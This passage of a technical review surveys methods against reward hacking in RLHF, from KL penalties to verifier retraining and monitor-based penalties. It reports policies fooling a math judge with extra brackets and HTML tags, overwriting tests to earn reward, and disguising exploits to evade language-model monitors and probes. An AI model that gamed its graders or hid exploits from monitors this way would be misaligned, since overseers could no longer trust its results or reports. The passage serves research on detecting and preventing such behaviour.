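A KL penalty also protects poorly against very large grader errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that it fails when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge overestimates are rare but not rare enough to ignore. If the grader overrates an answer by 1,000 points, and the policy raises that answer's probability from one in a billion to 1 per cent, the policy gains 10 points on average with a KL divergence of only 0.15. Even with β at 10, the penalty subtracts only 1.5 points. A judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 cannot make errors that large, so a strong enough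 penalty would contain the damage, though it would also limit what the policy can learn.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. They therefore left it out of their other reinforcement learning runs, but warned that the result might depend on the training settings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is more favourable to the penalty, stating that a stronger one reduces overoptimisation at a given divergence but may require more training steps.

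If the KL penalty mainly acts as an early stop, a well-chosen stopping point should do at least as well. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter policy. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting policy had higher win rates than one trained with a KL penalty.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge", because it limits how far the policy can follow a faulty grader but does not correct the grader. Some recent large training runs omit the penalty, but they mostly use rule-based rewards, so they provide little evidence about learned graders.

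### Behaviour-supported optimisation

The reward model that Dai and colleagues tested became unreliable on answers containing a token that its training data did not support. Their remedy, behaviour-supported policy optimisation, penalises only those tokens. They give the reward model a second output, which predicts the next token in that data. A token counts as supported if its predicted probability is above zero. Since a neural network gives every token at least a tiny probability, the method needs a cut-off in practice.

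PPO trains a value function alongside the policy to estimate how much reward a partial answer will eventually earn. The method sets this estimate to the lowest possible value after an unsupported token and calculates it as usual after a supported one. The policy therefore learns to avoid unsupported tokens, but the method does not limit how far it can move among supported ones. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealised version keeps improving until it reaches the policy with the highest proxy reward among those that use only supported tokens.

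The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters, and scored it with an 8-billion-parameter gold grader. Most of the alternatives, which included a KL penalty, a cap on the proxy reward and ensembles of four reward models, led to overoptimisation. With the new method, the gold score kept rising and ended highest. The policy also avoided overoptimisation at larger KL divergences than policies trained with a KL penalty did. This is good evidence that distance from the starting policy was the wrong thing to limit in this setting, though the gold grader was another model, not a person.

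The method assumes that the reward model is reliable wherever its data supports the answer, so it does not correct a fixed preference for length. It can also steer the policy away from good answers. A correct proof that uses a technique missing from the reward data may contain unsupported tokens, and the policy will learn to avoid it as it would avoid nonsense. Dai and colleagues note that an unfamiliar kind of prompt may have no supported answers.

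Over-long answers might also count as supported. After 2,000 words of a derivation, "therefore" is still a plausible next word, and the network may give it a high probability even if no answer in the reward data ran that long. Every token could then count as supported although the whole answer is far outside the grader's range. Dai and colleagues compared supported with unsupported answers but did not separate them by length.

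### Gradient regularisation

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* takes a different approach, based on how sharply the proxy reward changes. A judge might give full marks to a wrong answer with one odd arrangement of brackets but not to answers that differ from it only slightly. A policy that uses this exploit is at a sharp peak, where a small change in its parameters would remove much of the reward. At a flat peak, similar answers get similar proxy rewards. If the true reward also changes gradually between similar answers, a sudden jump in the proxy reward must be a grading error, so the grader should be more accurate on answers from a policy at a flat peak.

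The method therefore maximises

proxy reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

where the gradient measures how fast the average proxy reward changes with the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Estimating the extra term requires a second gradient calculation at slightly shifted parameters. In one set-up, this lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small addition to the 7.4 seconds that it took to generate the answers.

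The clearest test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge received the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, and scored the response from 1 to 5. For comparison, the researchers trained other policies with a rule that checked the answer and its format. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

| Reward | Policy parameters | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
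|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the smaller policy was trained against the judge without regularisation, the judge's score climbed steeply, but accuracy peaked early. The policy had started adding extra brackets and new HTML tags, which fooled the judge even though it had the correct answer to compare with. The gradient grew as this exploitation began.

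The KL penalty kept the larger policy from collapsing, but it lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by 8 points when the rule was the grader. Gradient regularisation did not reduce accuracy in these tests, and only slightly worsened adherence to the required format. Even so, the smaller policy did 15 points worse with the judge than with the rule. Gradient regularisation also helped when the grader was a trained reward model. On open-ended requests, a 3-billion-parameter policy won 59.2 per cent of comparisons with reference answers using gradient regularisation, 52.8 per cent using a KL penalty and 44.2 per cent using neither.

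The theory behind the method fits mathematics poorly, because changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that a grader's reward might have a flat peak in the wrong place, although they did not observe one. A blind spot for long answers could be such a peak. If a grader accepts nearly every 3,000-word solution, the exploit works so reliably that small changes to the policy hardly affect the reward, and the gradient is therefore small.

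### Regularising the reward model

Regularisation can also be applied to the grader's training, in the hope that it will judge unfamiliar answers better. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trace some failures to the vectors a reward model uses to represent answers. Ordinary preference training can separate good answers from bad ones by making these vectors longer, which makes their lengths vary widely. Hong and colleagues add a penalty equal to the square of the average score in each training batch, which pulls the average towards zero.

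The penalised reward models agreed better with a gold grader on new prompts, on answers from language models that had supplied no training answers, and on both together. A policy trained against an 8-billion-parameter version gave answers that were 40 per cent shorter, and its AlpacaEval win rate rose by 7 per cent.

The reason the penalty works is less clear. Hong and colleagues argue that it pushes hardest on extreme scores. But the penalty is the square of the batch's average score, so it pushes every score in the batch by the same amount, and a batch with scores of +10 and −10 incurs no penalty. The benefit may also depend on the setting. *BaseReward* (2025), a report on a reward model for text and images, tested a related zero-centring penalty and a length correction but used neither by default.

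*reWordBench* (2025) trains reward models to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. The models also became more robust to changes very unlike paraphrasing, and a language-model judge preferred the outputs obtained using them. These studies of regularised reward models vary the wording, the prompt or the source of the answers, so they do not show whether the graders can judge longer arguments.

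### The DeepSeekMath-V2 cycle

Developers can extend a grader's range directly by collecting the policy's new answers, labeling them and retraining the grader. The Atari experiments gave early support for this, because persistent exploitation appeared only when the researchers froze the feedback. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer for a program to check.

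The grader, called the verifier, is a language model that lists the flaws in a proof and then scores it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs of competition problems. The verifier was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

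The verifier could still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while listing flaws that did not exist. The mathematicians therefore also marked some of the verifier's reports, and Shao and colleagues used these marks to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. The average quality of the reports, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

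The policy, called the generator, starts from the verifier's weights. It writes a proof followed by a critique of that proof, and if the format is correct it earns

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × critique score

The critique scores well if its verdict matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier approves its reasoning. If the verifier gives a proof 0, an accurate critique earns 0.24 and a claim that the proof is perfect earns nothing, which discourages bluffing as long as the verifier is right. But if the verifier wrongly gives 1 to a proof with a minor gap, the reward favours repeating that mistake, because a critique that points out the gap brings the total to at most 0.88, while one that calls the proof perfect can bring it to 1.

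As the generator improves, it writes proofs whose flaws the verifier may miss on a single reading. Shao and colleagues label these proofs and use them to train the next verifier, which grades the next generator.

### Who labels the hard proofs?

The mathematicians needed more time as the problems became harder and the errors subtler. Shao and colleagues first helped them by running the verifier several times on each proof and showing them the possible flaws it found. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the mathematicians. The verifier reads each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every report of a flaw. If enough of the reports with the lowest score pass, the proof gets that score. If no reading finds a genuine flaw, the proof gets a score of 1. Otherwise, the procedure discards the proof or refers it to an expert.

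Repeated reading works well against errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If each reading has a 5 per cent chance of detecting an error, 64 independent readings will detect it at least once 96 per cent of the time. But more readings do not help with errors that the verifier never detects, and policy training exploits these. A proof with only such errors gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept it. The meta-verifier removes false alarms but cannot prevent this, because it checks only flaws that were reported in some reading.

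In quality checks, the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments. This is reassuring for competition problems, which experts can still mark, but nobody could run the same check on a proof too long or difficult for any available expert. Prover-verifier games avoid this limitation only by using problems with known answers.

Mathematicians judged that the finished system had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. These marks came from outside the system's own verifier, so they show that it can write correct proofs. They also reflect a very large search, in which the system started with 64 proofs for each problem, checked each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. The proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks.

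The generator also outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a separate test of 91 problems, but this is weaker evidence because the final verifier graded the test, and the generator had been trained to score well with that kind of verifier.

None of these results isolates the effect of retraining. Isolating it would require training a second generator for just as long against a verifier frozen after the first round, and having experts mark both generators' proofs. Shao and colleagues report no such comparison. Their results show that a system with a retrained verifier can succeed on difficult proofs, but the search, the self-critique and the starting model may account for much of the success.

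### A reward model retrained on known exploits

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested retraining more directly in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a policy to reply to patients as a counsellor would, using a reward model fitted to about 30,000 preferences derived from psychologists' annotations. The proxy reward kept rising, but the score on an outside benchmark rose and then fell. By the end, about 60 per cent of replies began with "Okay".

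They collected the habits the policies had picked up and built about 15,000 new preference pairs. In each pair, the preferred reply showed none of the habits and the rejected reply showed at least one. They added these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model and trained a policy against it. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. The policy's new habits were mostly different from the old ones.

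The reward model's accuracy on its test set was 78.48 per cent before retraining and 78.61 per cent after it. The test therefore did not predict that many of the policy's old habits would disappear or that new ones would replace them.

The experiment covers one round of retraining on one task. Its new labels are also weaker than fresh judgments from psychologists would have been, because Baldo and colleagues chose preferred replies from those that the old reward model scored above its 75th percentile. Any other feature that the old model overrated could therefore have carried over into the new training data. Repeated retraining with independent labels might do better, but the result shows that a grader can still be unsafe after its known exploits are removed.

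*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method for repairing faulty reward functions in simulated control tasks. Unlike the Atari agents, policies trained from scratch on the repaired functions performed almost optimally in the three tasks tested. But in the simulated glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used. The repair seems to have covered only the behaviour that policies reached in the original number of steps.

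### Correcting the reward during training

Developers can add penalties while the policy trains instead of retraining the reward model. In Baldo and colleagues' proposed method, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and their scores every five steps, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to reward, and may add one to a list. A smaller judge then checks every answer for the listed habits, and the answer loses half a point for each one found. The method drops a penalty when the policy stops triggering it.

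With these penalties, the policy finished at 3.80 on the counselling benchmark, compared with 3.37 without them, and at 60.5 rather than 54.8 in creative writing. Its best scores during training were also higher on both tasks. The penalties apply only after a habit appears in the sampled answers and the language model flags it as a fault, so they are better suited to repeated openings and formulaic questions than to a missing step in a long proof.

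A penalty of this kind depends on another learned grader, which the policy may also learn to exploit. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using a 4-billion-parameter policy that could earn full reward on programming problems by overwriting the tests. The main reward came from a program that ran the tests, not from a learned grader, but the researchers subtracted a penalty whenever a learned monitor flagged an answer. One monitor was a prompted language model, and another was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations.

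Most runs with either monitor still ended in exploitation. Wong and colleagues compared these monitors with artificial ones that had access to the correct verdicts but randomly gave some wrong ones. Artificial monitors with 70 or 90 per cent accuracy did at least as well as real ones that had been at least as accurate before training. The researchers estimated that under the 90 per cent monitor, overwriting the tests would earn 0.8 points on average and a genuine attempt about 1.25. Unlike the artificial monitors' random errors, the real monitors' errors followed a pattern that the policy could exploit.

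The policy learned to make its exploits look innocent to the language-model judge. For example, 29 per cent of exploits had an explanation after the code with the judge, compared with 5 per cent without a monitor. In three runs, this judge's accuracy on the trained policy's answers fell by 43 per cent, and that of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 per cent. Four judges were about equally accurate before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during it.

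Larger or more frequent penalties suppressed exploitation better but increased the policy's incentive to evade the monitor. With the heaviest graded penalty from the probe, the policy ended up writing only wrong answers in 40 per cent of runs. Dropping flagged answers from the update, instead of penalising them, kept the policy from changing its internal representations to evade the probe, but the policy could still exploit errors the probe already made.

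Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on answers from three earlier runs in which the policy had learned to overwrite the tests. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, they found no exploitation and no sign that the policy's representations had shifted to evade it. The probe also suppressed exploitation in seven runs with different random seeds, but in those runs the representations shifted about as much as they had with a probe trained on general data. Training on past exploits protected best when the same run was repeated, which developers of a new policy would rarely do.
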